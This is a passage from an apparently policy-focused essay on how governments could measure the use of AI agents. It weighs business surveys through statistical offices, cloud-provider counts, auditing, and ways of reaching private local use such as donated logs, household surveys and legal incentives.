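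Reporting could also expose commercial secrets, because figures on which industries use which models would be valuable to rivals, although Stein and colleagues note that limited publication could also encourage useful competition. A statistical office would be a better recipient of the data than a competitor or an AI regulator with a case against the company. Britain's Office for National Statistics already receives aggregated data from payment companies, and the Digital Economy Act 2017 allows it to require businesses to answer surveys. A similar survey could ask a random sample of firms how many agent runs they had in a given week, how long the runs lasted and who approved the actions, whichever models the firms used.

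That survey would cover ZDR, cloud and local use in businesses together, which no developer or cloud company can do. It would also avoid much of the double counting when several providers report parts of the same run. Some firms would answer badly because they don't know what their software contains or don't keep logs. Auditors could check a few of these firms, and Illinois's audit rules offer a starting point. Under those rules, the auditor must have no financial interest in the company, and the company may require the auditor to read sensitive material on its premises without taking copies.

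If a government could extend reporting beyond developers in only two ways, counts from the large cloud providers and a compulsory sample survey of businesses would probably add the most information for the least intrusion. The cloud providers would supply frequent figures on the volume of usage, and the survey would show how much human direction that usage involved.

### Reaching private local use

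Neither measure covers a person who runs an agent at home on a downloaded model. Stein and colleagues observe that these hosts are many and small, so collecting usage data from them at scale would be difficult. A government could require inference programs to report to it, or inspect people's computers, but privacy advocates fear this kind of surveillance. It also wouldn't work well, since users can modify open-source programs and disconnect their machines from the internet.

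Less intrusive methods can reach part of this use:

- **Donated data.** People could agree to share counts or selected logs from their own agents. Researchers have already built datasets of chatbot conversations with users' consent. Volunteers are unlikely to be typical, but repeated reports from the same people could show whether their habits were changing.
- **Household surveys.** A statistical office could ask a random sample of people whether they run agents at home and how closely they watch them. Respondents might be wrong about the details, and those with something to hide could lie or refuse.
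- **Evidence from services.** Banks, code hosts and shops could count the agents that identify themselves, including local ones.
- **Legal incentives.** Chan and colleagues suggest that courts or regulators could take voluntary safeguards, such as identifiers, into account when a user's agent causes harm. American health regulators already treat recognised security practices this way when they set fines.

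When agents run on rented servers, the company that rents out the servers is another possible source of information. It can notice a customer using hundreds of GPUs for weeks and ask whether the customer is running agents and what records it keeps. Chan and colleagues propose this for large deployments, where the potential harm is greatest. A hobbyist using one graphics card would be too small to notice, and the company would have little reason to look.

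For some purposes, the usage these methods miss matters less than its size suggests. An agent that sorts family photographs on a disconnected laptop adds to the total number of autonomous runs but is hardly a significant deployment. To affect strangers, a local agent usually has to act on something outside the user's computer, such as a bank account, a website or a machine in a factory. A survey of businesses can reach a factory's owner, and safety inspectors can investigate an accident there without knowing in advance which model was involved.

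Malicious use remains the hardest case because criminals won't donate logs, answer surveys truthfully or attach identifiers. Victims and the owners of hijacked servers may have the only records anyone else can examine. Those records could help investigators reconstruct a particular attack, but not estimate how many similar agents were running or how many attempts failed unnoticed.
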